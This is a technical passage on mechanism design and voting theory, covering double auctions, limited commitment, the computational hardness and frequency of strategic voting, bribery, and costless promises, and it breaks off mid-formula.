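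$$\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac16,$$

where $t$ is the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. The traders need twice as much as there is to share. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism runs into the same deficit when it gives each of them the entire gain. The theorem shows that no cleverer payments can remove it.

A mechanism can meet all four conditions if the seller's and buyer's ranges of values don't overlap. For example, if the seller's value is always below 0.4 and the buyer's is always above 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 works.

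For values between 0 and 1, the best feasible result is trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that a simple double auction can achieve this. Both traders name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value $v$ offers $\tfrac23 v + \tfrac1{12}$ and a seller with value $c$ asks for $\tfrac23 c + \tfrac14$. Only 9 in 32 pairs trade, although half should. But the missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the traders still obtain about 84 per cent of the possible gain.

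### When the designer can't keep her word

The revelation principle assumes that the administrator keeps his promise after hearing the reports. The seller who commits to a price of 10 will be tempted to lower it when the buyer reports 4, because she still has the item and now knows that the buyer would pay 4 for it.

Suppose she can't stop herself from making a second offer after a delay, and the delay costs both sides a tenth of whatever they would gain. If the buyer is honest, a report of 4 leads her to offer him the item for 4 later. A buyer with a value of 10 could therefore gain $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ by pretending, so she can charge him at most 4.6 for buying at once. Her average revenue is

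$$\tfrac12(4.6) + \tfrac12(0.9 \times 4) = 4.1.$$

She does better if he sometimes lies. Let a buyer with a value of 10 admit it one time in three and pay 10 at once. The rest of the time he reports 4. A report of 4 now comes from a buyer with a value of 10 in two cases out of five, so a second offer of 10 earns her as much on average as an offer of 4. She can therefore keep the price at 10 without breaking her word, and the buyer gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth. Her average revenue is

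$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac13 \times 10 + \tfrac23 \times 0.9 \times 10\right) \approx 4.67.$$

This is less than the 5 she could earn with full commitment but more than she would earn from honest reports. Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz proved in 2001 that a designer in this position with a single agent can still ask for the agent's type, but she may have to settle for an agent who answers truthfully only some of the time. They also showed that this weaker principle fails with two or more agents, and she may need messages other than types.

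A designer who can't commit may therefore prefer to know less. If she learns the buyer's exact value, she will use it against him, and because he knows this, he will demand compensation for revealing it. The revelation principle is a poor guide to any institution that can change its rules after people have answered, such as a government that sets next year's targets from this year's results.

### When there is more than one equilibrium

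The principle also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be others. Suppose two inspectors both know which of two bridges is unsafe. The city pays each of them 100 if they name the same bridge, which it then closes. If they disagree, it closes both bridges and pays them nothing. Honesty is an equilibrium, but it is also an equilibrium for both inspectors to always name the safe bridge, since an inspector who switched to the truth on her own would lose her 100.

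A strategyproof mechanism can also have bad equilibria. In a second-price auction between bidders with values of 10 and 4, the bidder with the lower value might bid 20 while the other bids zero. Neither can gain by changing only her own bid, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less. This equilibrium is easier to dismiss than the inspectors' because the low-value bidder risks paying more than 4 by bidding 20 and can never do better than by bidding 4, whereas the inspectors have no such reason to prefer the truth.

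Theorists who look for the designer's best mechanism usually assume that agents will play the equilibrium she prefers. This extends the assumption that a follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. A seller with one buyer could settle a tie by changing the price slightly, but such a change may not remove a bad equilibrium among several agents.

In 1977 Maskin asked when a designer can ensure that every equilibrium leads to an outcome the designer's rule accepts, if the agents know one another's preferences. The rule may accept several outcomes. Maskin proved that this is possible only if the rule is monotonic, meaning that an accepted outcome stays accepted if no agent moves any alternative from below it to above it. With at least three agents, it is possible whenever the rule is monotonic and accepts any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank first.

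The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem used monotonicity to show that there must be a dictator. Maskin's theorem is therefore most useful when several outcomes are acceptable or when the possible preferences are restricted, as they are when the outcomes include payments.

The double auction also has bad equilibria. If the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always offers 0, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and they never trade. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that in 1991 Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava, building on Maskin's work, found that another mechanism can have a single equilibrium with the same expected gains as the double auction at its best.

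## Whether manipulation is hard to compute or rare, from 1989

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that under almost any voting rule, some voter will sometimes gain by lying, but she still has to work out which lie to tell. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that this could be a defence, because a manipulable rule may be safe in practice if a useful lie takes too long to find.

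A problem is in the class *P* if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial* time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm.

In the usual version of the manipulation problem, a voter knows the rule and everyone else's ballot, and asks whether she can cast a ballot that elects a given candidate. Real voters know much less, but Conitzer and Walsh note that researchers defend the assumption of full information by arguing that a problem that is NP-hard under it stays NP-hard when the voter has only probabilities for the other ballots.

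### Building a ballot one place at a time

For many rules, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found a quick way to construct a manipulating ballot. Suppose four candidates stand under the Borda count, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to fourth place. Two voters have cast the ballots b, a, c, d and b, a, d, c, so b has 6 points, a has 4, and c and d have 1 each. The third voter's true ranking is a, b, c, d. If she votes honestly, b beats a by 8 points to 7.

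The algorithm ranks candidate *a* first on her ballot, which brings *a*'s total to 7 points. It then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can take it without beating *a*. If ties favour *a*, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Place on her ballot | Candidate tried | Candidate's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (2 points) | b | 8 | Rejected, because b would beat a |
| Second (2 points) | c | 3 | Accepted |
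| Third (1 point) | b | 7 | Accepted, because a wins the tie |
| Fourth (0 points) | d | 1 | Accepted |

The ballot a, c, b, d therefore elects a. If ties were broken against a, the algorithm would also reject b for third place and return a, c, d, b, which elects a by 7 points to 6.

If no remaining candidate fits the next place, no ballot will elect a. Suppose some ballot did. Let x be the highest-ranked candidate on this ballot among those the algorithm had not yet placed. All the other unplaced candidates are below x, so x gets at least as many points as in the place where the algorithm rejected x. Those points were enough to beat a even with a at the top of the ballot, so a cannot win here either.

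With 20 candidates, the voter has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible ballots, but the algorithm needs at most 190 checks. It works for any rule that elects the candidate with the highest score, provided that the scores can be computed quickly and that a candidate's score never falls when a voter changes her ballot without moving any rival from below that candidate to above. Plurality meets these conditions, as do the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each candidate beats in a majority vote, and *maximin*, which scores each candidate by the fewest votes the candidate gets against any single rival.

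### Rules that defeat the algorithm

Under the *single transferable vote*, also called instant-runoff voting when there is only one seat, the organisers repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places and transfer that candidate's ballots to the voters' next choices. Suppose five voters rank the candidates a > b > c, four rank them b > a > c, and four rank them c > b > a. Ties favour the candidate earlier in the alphabet. One more voter wants a to win.

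If she puts a first, a has 6 votes and b and c have 4 each. The organisers eliminate c, whose votes pass to b, and b wins by 8 to 6. If she puts c first, a and c have 5 votes each and b has 4. The organisers eliminate b, whose votes pass to a, and a wins by 9 to 5. The greedy algorithm would fail here because it begins by putting a first.

With three candidates, a voter can try all six ballots. But in 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that the single transferable vote is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. Other researchers later proved the same for *Baldwin's rule* and *ranked pairs*. Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. Ranked pairs builds a ranking by accepting majority victories from the largest to the smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle.

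Manipulating Borda is easy for one voter, who can use the greedy algorithm, but NP-hard for two voters who have to coordinate. Designers can also make manipulation hard deliberately. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2003 that it often becomes hard if the candidates first meet in pairs and only the winner of each pair goes on to the main vote.

These proofs require many candidates. When there are few, even a large coalition has a manageable number of options, because only the number of members casting each possible ranking matters. That count is not enough when votes have different weights, as they do at shareholders' meetings.

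### A proof with three candidates

Under the veto rule, also called antiplurality, each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Conitzer and Walsh prove that a coalition with weighted votes faces an NP-hard problem under this rule even with three candidates. The proof starts from the *partition* problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The task is to decide whether a list of whole numbers $w_1,\dots,w_k$ with an even total $W$ can be split into two groups that each add up to $W/2$.

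The reduction turns the list into an election between a, b and c. One voter outside the coalition has weight $W-1$ and vetoes a. For each number $w_i$, the coalition has a member with weight $2w_i$. The coalition wants a to win, so its members should veto only b or c.

If the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, the members who represent one group veto b and the others veto c. Then b and c each receive vetoes with a total weight of $W$. Since a receives only $W-1$, a wins.

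If the numbers cannot be divided equally, one of the two groups adds up to at most $W/2 - 1$ however the members vote. Its candidate receives at most $W-2$, less than $W-1$, so $a$ loses. The coalition can therefore elect $a$ exactly when the partition problem has a solution, and anyone who could quickly find the coalition's best ballots could also quickly solve every partition problem.

For example, if the numbers are 5, 4, 3 and 2, the outside voter has weight 13 and vetoes a, and the coalition members have weights 10, 8, 6 and 4. If the members with weights 10 and 4 veto b and the others veto c, b and c each receive 14 vetoes and a wins with 13. If the numbers are 5, 5 and 4, the total is the same, but the most even split is 9 and 5. One of a's rivals then receives at most 10 vetoes, fewer than a's 13, so the coalition fails.

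A similar proof works for every rule that awards a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot, except plurality. The problem is hard only when the weights are large, because dynamic programming, a standard technique, solves it quickly when they are small whole numbers.

### What a failed lie could be worth

A designer might gain if agents could not find their best lies. By the revelation principle, a truthful mechanism can match any equilibrium of a manipulable one, but the argument assumes that agents play their best strategies. In 2004 Conitzer and Sandholm constructed an example in which a manipulable mechanism does better when agents fail to do so. *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, by Othman and Sandholm, restates the example with numbers.

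A manager needs a team, which may include people who are friends with each other. A team without friends is worth 1 to her, and a team with friends is worth 0. She gains a further 3 if she prefers one kind of team and gets it. The personnel director gains 2 from a team with friends.

When the manager has no such preference, a team with friends gives the two of them a total of 2, and a team without friends gives them 1. But no truthful mechanism can give her a team with friends while giving managers who prefer a team without friends what they want, because she would claim to have that preference too. So the best truthful mechanism gives her a team without friends.

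Suppose the designer gives her a team with friends unless she asks for one without. Her best response is to ask for one without, which brings the total back to 1. But to carry out the lie, she must find a group of a given size in which no two people are friends, which is NP-hard. If she fails, the total is 2. The designer therefore does at least as well as under the best truthful mechanism, and better when she fails to find such a group.

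Othman and Sandholm call such mechanisms *manipulation-optimal* and prove that they are very limited, because no agent can have two types whose best lies lead to different outcomes. Suppose an agent's best lie is $x$ if she is type 1 and $y$ if she is type 2. If type 1 mistakenly says $y$, the designer must gain even though the agent does not. So everyone else, including the designer, must gain overall when the report changes from $x$ to $y$. If type 2 mistakenly says $x$, the same reasoning implies that they must also gain overall when the report changes from $y$ to $x$, which is a contradiction.

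Even within this limit, a designer who wants to maximise the agents' total payoff cannot benefit if there is only one agent, because the total is then that agent's payoff, which her mistake reduces. Othman and Sandholm also point out that an agent who can't find her best lie may submit her best guess instead of telling the truth. Their result is less discouraging for elections, where no reasonable truthful rule exists for comparison, but hardness would still have to stop voters from finding useful lies.

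### Where the hard cases are

An NP-hardness proof shows only that every algorithm will be slow on some elections, which might never occur in practice. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, tested this for the veto rule with three candidates. In his experiments, $n$ voters with random weights veto candidates at random, and a coalition of $m$ more voters then tries to elect its favourite. He generated 10,000 elections for each setting and found that the coalition's chance of success closely followed

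$$1 - \tfrac23 e^{-m/\sqrt n}.$$

With no manipulators, the chance of success is one third, which is the chance that the candidate has already won. On this curve, 100 manipulators who join 10,000 voters succeed about 75 per cent of the time. Walsh's program needed only a few steps of search to find ballots that would work or prove that none would, even when the number of manipulators made the answer uncertain.

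He did find hard cases in what he called "hung" elections, where every other voter vetoes the coalition's candidate and the coalition has exactly twice their weight. The coalition then has to divide its vetoes exactly in half, as in the proof. But when he let a single outside voter with a similar weight vote at random, the problem became easy again.

Walsh argued that the calculation is difficult only when the coalition has almost exactly the weight it needs. Votes cast at random usually leave a gap that the coalition can either close easily or not close at all. He estimated, using a heuristic argument rather than a proof, that hard cases become exponentially rarer as the coalition grows.

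Other hardness results also offer only weak protection against manipulation. In 2007 Conitzer and two colleagues published an algorithm for a single manipulator under the single transferable vote. Its worst-case running time grows like $1.62^m$ for $m$ candidates. For 20 candidates that is about 15,000, a tiny fraction of the number of possible ballots. According to Conitzer and Walsh, Walsh's experiments in 2010 showed that the algorithm often finishes quickly even with hundreds of candidates.

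Coordinating a coalition under Borda is NP-hard too, but a greedy method is nearly optimal. Each member in turn puts the coalition's candidate first and ranks the others from the lowest current score to the highest. Michael Zuckerman and colleagues proved in 2009 that this method needs at most one more manipulator than the best possible plan. The hardness result therefore offers little protection against a coalition of 50 that can recruit one more member.

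### How large a coalition has to be

The square root in Walsh's formula comes from how the margin between candidates grows with the number of voters. If 10,000 people choose at random between two candidates, the totals typically differ by about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ votes. A coalition much smaller than this can rarely change the result, while a much larger one usually can.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved in 2007 that this holds for most rules that award points by place, under a wide range of assumptions about the votes. As the number of voters $n$ grows, the chance that a coalition can change the result tends to 0 if the coalition grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, and to 1 if it grows faster. In 2008 Lirong Xia and Conitzer extended the result to a much larger class of rules, including the single transferable vote, Copeland and maximin. They showed that when all rankings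 are equally likely, a coalition well above this threshold can almost always use a simple greedy procedure to elect any candidate it likes.

Earlier work left open the case of coalitions of about $\sqrt n$ members, where the hard problems might have been. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, showed that the chance of success for a coalition of $c\sqrt n$ members rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $c$ increases, as it did in Walsh's experiments. They concluded that the problem may not be very hard in practice even at this size.

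The upper half of the threshold depends on the race being close. If 52 per cent of voters prefer one of two leading candidates and 48 per cent prefer the other, the gap is 400 votes among 10,000 voters but 40,000 among a million. To change the result, the coalition must then grow in proportion to the electorate rather than to its square root.

### How many profiles a lone voter can exploit

The rule described earlier that differs from a dictatorship at just one profile can be manipulated at only 5 of the 216 profiles. Researchers wanted to know whether a rule less similar to a dictatorship could be manipulated at so few profiles.

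Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, proved that with three alternatives it cannot. They assume that every profile is equally likely, and they measure the distance between two rules by the share of profiles at which the results differ. The rule with one exception is therefore at a distance of 1/216 from a dictatorship. Let $M_i$ be the probability that voter $i$ gains by replacing her true ranking with a random one. If a rule is at a distance of at least $\varepsilon$ from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners, then

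$$\sum_i M_i \ge C\varepsilon^6,$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that does not depend on the number of voters. If the rule is also *neutral*, meaning that it treats all alternatives alike, the bound improves to $C'\varepsilon^2$.

For plurality with three voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, the voters' manipulation powers sum to 2/27, so a random voter who submits a random ballot gains about once in 40 tries. Each voter has less influence in a larger electorate, and Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality with $n$ voters, any given voter can manipulate at most a share of profiles proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Their theorem guarantees only that at least one voter has a manipulation power on the order of $1/n$.

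The proof resembles Gibbard's derivation from Arrow's theorem, with small probabilities in place of exact conditions. If random lies seldom succeed, the choice between a and b seldom depends on where voters rank a third alternative, c. One can use such a rule to build a group preference between each pair of alternatives, and these preferences rarely form a cycle. A quantitative version of Arrow's theorem then implies that the group preferences are either close to a dictatorship or nearly always put one alternative first or last. In the second case, the original rule almost never elects one of the three alternatives.

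With more alternatives, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, found a lower bound for neutral rules. With $n$ voters, $q \ge 4$ alternatives and a distance of $\varepsilon$ from dictatorship, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{10^4\, n^3\, q^{30}}.$$

They also showed that a voter can look for a lie that helps her by randomly reordering four neighbouring alternatives on her ballot. For a random voter at a random profile, the chance that this succeeds has a lower bound of the same kind.

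Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the assumption that the rule treats all alternatives alike. Real elections sometimes violate it, because an ineligible candidate may still be on the ballot. In the 2010 elections for the New York State Senate, a dead man received 828 votes. For any rule with $k \ge 3$ alternatives at a distance of at least $\varepsilon$ from every rule that nobody can manipulate, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

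$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67}\, k^{166}}.$$

With 1,000 voters, four alternatives and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound for neutral rules is about $10^{-33}$ and the general one is about $10^{-355}$. These figures are too small to be useful for an actual election. Mossel and Rácz state that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them. The bounds matter because they are polynomial, so manipulable profiles cannot become exponentially rare as the numbers of voters and alternatives grow.

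Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why hardness might still offer some protection: real votes are not uniformly random, the result for four or more alternatives applied only to neutral rules, and perhaps only a few voters can find useful lies. Mossel and Rácz later removed the restriction to neutral rules. The other two reasons remain, and the one about random votes seems more serious, because real elections often have a candidate who is clearly ahead.

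### Manipulation in recorded preferences

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) measured how often groups of voters could have manipulated elections with real preferences. He used 2,243 sets of rankings from Netflix ratings and 162 from political elections collected by FairVote, and made several randomly perturbed copies of each. The elections had 3 to 11 candidates. He counted a set of rankings as manipulable if some group of voters could misreport together and elect someone they all preferred to the winner under honest voting, while everyone else voted honestly.

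Instant-runoff voting was by far the most resistant to manipulation. In the Netflix data, groups could manipulate it in fewer than 12 per cent of profiles, whatever the number of candidates. The veto rule was almost always manipulable. The political elections were much less manipulable overall, but the rules ranked in a very similar order.

Durand explains this order with a model in which each voter adopts one common ranking with probability $\theta$ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Each rule has a critical value of $\theta$. In a large electorate, a group can almost always manipulate the rule when $\theta$ is below this value and almost never when it is above, so rules with lower critical values are more resistant.

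| Rule | Critical value of $\theta$ for $m$ candidates | With 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with a runoff between the top two | $(m-3)/(5m-3)$ | 0.09 |
| Maximin, ranked pairs | 1/7 | 0.14 |
| Baldwin | $(m-2)/(4m-5)$ | 0.20 |
| Plurality | $(m-2)/(3m-2)$ | 0.23 |
| Copeland | 1/4 (for $m \ge 5$) | 0.25 |
| Borda | $(m-2)/(m+1)$ | 0.50 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 |

The value for plurality is easy to derive. The leading candidate is first on a share $\theta + (1-\theta)/m$ of the ballots. Half of the voters with random rankings prefer a given rival to the leader, so a coalition for that rival has a share $(1-\theta)/2$. It succeeds if

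$$\frac{1-\theta}{2} > \theta + \frac{1-\theta}{m},$$

which rearranges to $\theta < (m-2)/(3m-2)$. The veto rule does badly because a ballot shows only who is last. A candidate whom most voters love receives no fewer vetoes, on average, than one whom they merely don't rank last, so the honest result is usually close.

Instant-runoff voting resists manipulation when one candidate w has more than an average share of first places, both in the full field and after any set of her rivals is removed. Suppose a coalition wants to elect d instead. While both candidates remain, every voter who ranks w first among those left prefers w to d, so none of these voters is in the coalition. Their votes keep w above the average, so she can't be in last place and the coalition can't eliminate her before d. In Durand's model, such a candidate almost always exists in a large electorate if $\theta$ is above zero.

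The single transferable vote is thus both rarely manipulable and NP-hard to manipulate, but its resistance in these data does not come from computational hardness. Ranked pairs is also NP-hard to manipulate, while manipulations of the *Schulze* rule, which compares candidates through chains of majority victories, are easy to compute even for a coalition. Yet Durand found that the shares of profiles in which groups could manipulate these two rules differed by less than half a percentage point.

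The ranking of rules depends on the model of the voters. *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* (2019) treats every possible division of the electorate among the rankings as equally likely, and with four or five candidates it finds the veto rule much less manipulable than plurality or Borda. Durand's figures have the advantage of using recorded preferences, but many of the political ballots were incomplete and he filled them in at random. His measure also assumes that a group of up to nearly half the electorate coordinates perfectly and that no one else responds. It therefore measures how vulnerable a rule is to manipulation rather than how often people manipulate it.

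### Who gains when everyone votes strategically

Frequency is only one way to compare rules. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) distinguishes measures of how often manipulation is possible from measures of what it costs and what the liar gains. In 2009, Campbell and Kelly proposed measuring the gain by the largest number of places a lie can move the outcome up the voter's own ranking. But a lie that helps the voter may hurt other people.

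The 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, which tests language models as voters, therefore records both whether a model's ballot improved the result for that voter and how the average utility of the whole electorate changed. The choice of utilities can determine part of what it finds in advance. If each step up a ranking adds the same utility, an honest Borda count already elects the candidate with the highest average utility, so a successful lie can never raise that average. In the example with four candidates, the third voter's lie reduced the total from 8 to 7.

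*The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies* (Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou, 2016) instead counts how many voters prefer the result of strategic voting to that of honest voting. It considers only *strong equilibria*, in which no group of voters can change its ballots and make all its members better off. In large elections with three candidates, it finds that between half and two thirds of voters gain under both plurality and Borda. Under the veto rule, the share can range from one third to all.

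Under plurality with $m$ candidates, the share of voters who gain from the strategic result is at least a half and at most $1-1/m$. The lower limit holds because if more than half of the voters preferred the honest winner to the strategic one, they could all vote for the honest winner and elect her, so the strategic result would not be a strong equilibrium. The upper limit holds because the honest winner is the favourite of at least $1/m$ of the voters, who cannot gain from a change.

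Everyone can gain by misreporting under the veto rule because it ignores first choices. Suppose every voter ranks the candidates b, a, c. If they vote honestly, they all veto c, so a and b tie, and a wins the alphabetical tie-break although everyone prefers b. If they all veto a instead, b wins.

Demeze and colleagues illustrate their question with seven voters under plurality. Three rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, b, a. If everyone votes honestly, a wins. If the two supporters of b vote for c, then c wins and four of the seven voters are better off. This isn't a strong equilibrium, because the five voters who prefer b to c could elect b together. If the two supporters of c vote for b instead, b wins, the same four voters are better off than under honest voting, and no group can improve on the result.

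These figures are theoretical limits, not measurements of real elections, and they ignore how much each voter gains or loses. They also don't apply when majority preferences form a cycle, because then some majority can always overturn a plurality result, so there is no strong equilibrium. Above all, they assume groups can coordinate. When voters abandon a popular third candidate because they expect her to lose, a majority could elect her by acting together, but no single voter can do so by changing one ballot.

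## Influence through promises, information and the order of voting, from 2000

Under a strategyproof rule, an agent can't gain by misreporting, but she may still gain by changing what others report. Suppose three voters choose between a and b by majority, and only one of them prefers b. She can't elect b by misreporting, but she can pay another voter to switch, or give him information that changes his mind.

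Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three broad ways of influencing behaviour: changing people's incentives, making an outcome easier to achieve, and giving people information. Bribes and promises change incentives. A voter can also influence others by voting before them, because they then respond to a ballot she can't take back. In each of these cases, one party commits to something and the others respond in their own interest.

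| Means | Who leads | What the leader commits to | Constraint that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Another agent or an outsider | A payment for a particular report | The bribed agent must do better than by refusing |
| Promise | An outsider or another player | A payment for each combination of actions | The players must want to take the desired actions |
| Information | Whoever designs an investigation | What the investigation will reveal in each case | The audience must want to act as the result recommends |
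| Order | Each voter with others after her | Her ballot | Later voters choose their best ballots when their turns come |

### Paying another agent to misreport

In the earlier Vickrey-Clarke-Groves example, c won and agent 3 paid 1, the loss that her presence caused the other two. Agent 1 valued a at 10. If she had reported 9, c would still have won and nobody would have paid anything. So agent 3 could have given agent 1 ½ to misreport, and both would have gained.

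Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, asked when such deals are impossible. He considered rules that choose an alternative and also set payments. Suppose agent $i$ reports $\theta_i'$ while the others' reports stay fixed, and let $U_i(\theta_i')$ and $U_j(\theta_i')$ be the resulting payoffs of agents $i$ and $j$, judged by their true preferences. Agent $j$ can profitably bribe $i$ if some payment $b$ satisfies

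$$U_i(\theta_i') + b > U_i(\theta_i) \quad\text{and}\quad U_j(\theta_i') - b > U_j(\theta_i).$$

Such a payment exists exactly when the lie raises the sum of their two payoffs. A strategyproof rule is *bribe-proof* if no pair of agents can ever make such a deal. Schummer proved the following:

*If there are finitely many alternatives, and the agents' possible valuations are connected and rich, then a bribe-proof rule always produces the same result, whatever the agents report.*

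A set of possible valuations is *connected* if any valuation in it can change gradually into any other without leaving the set. It is *rich* if, for any valuation in the set and any alternative, another valuation in the set makes that alternative more attractive relative to all the rest. Even a dictatorship fails the test under these conditions, because the others can pay a dictator who is almost indifferent to choose differently.

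The proof first shows that agent $j$'s payoff can't jump when agent $i$'s type changes slightly. Under a strategyproof rule, $i$ in effect picks her best option from a menu, so her payoff changes gradually with her type. If the rule is bribe-proof, her honest report also maximises the sum of her payoff and $j$'s, so this sum changes gradually too. Therefore $j$'s payoff also changes gradually.

With finitely many alternatives, the menu is finite, so if $i$'s type changes by a small enough amount, her new choice was already one of her best options. An agent with the old type would therefore lose nothing by reporting the new one, and $j$ would pay her to do so if it raised $j$'s payoff. Hence no nearby report by $i$ can be better for $j$ than the honest one. Since this is true for every type $i$ might have, $j$'s payoff can never rise as $i$'s report changes, and because that payoff changes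 gradually, it must be constant. Thus nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's report. When valuations are rich, agents' preferences over results can differ so strongly that this is possible only if the result never changes.

Schummer extended the theorem to infinitely many alternatives under a smoothness condition taken from Holmström. In *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (2003), Mizukami later proved it under a weaker richness condition that requires neither smoothness nor a finite set of alternatives.

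The median rule can be an exception to the theorem, but it is bribe-proof only under very precise assumptions about how much people care. Suppose three committee members have peaks at 10, 40 and 90, and each loses exactly 1 for every unit between the budget and her peak. If the median moves from 40 to 50, the member at 90 gains 10 and the member at 40 loses 10, so no bribe can leave both better off. But if the member at 90 gains 3 per unit, she can pay the member at 40 a bribe of 20 to report 50, leaving each 10 better off. The rule also stops being bribe-proof if the budget has to be a multiple of ten. A median member with a peak at 44.9 prefers 40 to 50 by only 0.2, so a small bribe will change her report.

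In Schummer's other example, a man owns a noisy air conditioner, and the noise always costs his neighbour exactly 1. He may run it if he pays her 1, so she is equally well off whatever he does and has no reason to bribe him. This rule works because everyone already knows the cost of the noise.

Bribery requires trust, because the briber might not pay and the other agent might not lie. It also helps if the agents know each other's valuations. Suppose agents 1 and 3 don't know them and agree that agent 1 will report 9 and receive ½ whenever her true value for a is 10. If her true value is 9, she can claim that it is 10, collect the money and report 9 as she would have done anyway. Schummer recounts a 1996 result by Jacques Crémer that, for decisions between two alternatives, some Groves mechanisms are immune to pairs of agents who don't know each other's types and must find an agreement that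 neither can cheat. None is immune to groups of three, although two members of such a group could cheat the third.

Lack of information is less of a protection against manipulation in auctions. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* examines a simple contract in which one bidder pays another to stay out of the auction before it starts. The contract is fairly easy to enforce, since people can often see who takes part. The paper interprets its results as showing that no efficient and strategyproof auction resists very simple forms of collusion, even when bidders don't know one another's values.

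### The cost of buying an election

An outsider can also buy votes. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, studied how hard it is to work out whom to bribe. In their model, the briber knows every ballot, and each voter will vote however he wants if he pays her price.

Under plurality with equal votes and equal prices, the task is easy. The briber repeatedly buys a vote from a leading candidate and gives it to his own candidate, p, until p wins or the money runs out. He must choose votes more carefully if they have different weights. Suppose a has two supporters with weight 4, b has one with weight 5, and p has one with weight 2. Buying the heaviest vote leaves p with 7 and a with 8. Buying one of a's votes gives p 6, b 5 and a 4, so p wins.

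If only the weights or only the prices differ, the briber can still find the cheapest plan quickly. For each target total worth trying for p, he buys enough votes from each rival to bring that rival down to the target, then buys more if p is still short.

If voters differ in both weight and price, the problem is NP-complete even with two candidates. The proof again uses the partition problem. Each number in a list becomes a voter whose weight and price both equal that number. Everyone supports p's rival, the briber can spend half the total, and a tie is enough for p. The briber therefore succeeds exactly when the list can be split into two parts with equal sums. If the numbers are 5, 4, 3 and 2, he has 7 to spend and can buy the votes with weights 5 and 2, which produces a tie. If they are 5, 5 and 4, he can buy only one vote, and p loses by at least 9 to 5.

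Bribery can also be harder than strategic voting. Under approval voting, a voter who knows the other ballots can easily find her best one. But Faliszewski and colleagues proved that bribery is NP-complete if each payment buys a whole ballot. Bribery is easy if the briber pays separately for each approval he changes.

*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) found that bribery stays intractable in two special cases with a "frugal" briber, and suggested that it may therefore be infeasible in practice. This is too optimistic because, as with strategic voting, NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases, and a briber doesn't need the cheapest plan. With two candidates, he faces a version of the knapsack problem, for which fast methods can get within one per cent of the lowest cost.

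The voters' prices are a more serious obstacle. The model takes them as given, but in practice only the voter knows the least she would accept, and she has a reason to ask for more. Her price is therefore part of her type, and the briber is like a seller who doesn't know what the buyer will pay. If the ballot is secret, he also can't check whether she voted as agreed.

### Promises that cost nothing

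Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, showed that an outsider can sometimes change how people play a game by making a credible promise of payment, without ending up paying anything. The outsider can only commit to payments that depend on what the players do. He can't change the rules of the game, forbid an action or charge anyone. He assumes that nobody plays a dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse.

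Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. The outsider promises 10 to anyone who plays B while the other plays A. A player's payoffs are then as follows:

| | The other plays A | The other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| She plays A | 2 | 0 |
| She plays B, without the promise | 0 | 1 |
| She plays B, with the promise | 10 | 1 |

With the promise, B is better for each player whatever the other does, so both play B. Each gets 1 instead of the 2 they could have had, and the outsider pays nothing.

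The same method can also help the players. In an example by Monderer and Tennenholtz, two users choose between a fast service worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and sharing a service halves its value to each user. The outsider promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast service, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. User 1 now always prefers the fast service and user 2 the slow one, so they never share and the outsider pays nothing.

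More generally, let $z$ be the combination of strategies the outsider wants. The least he must be ready to pay is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big(U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i})\big),$$

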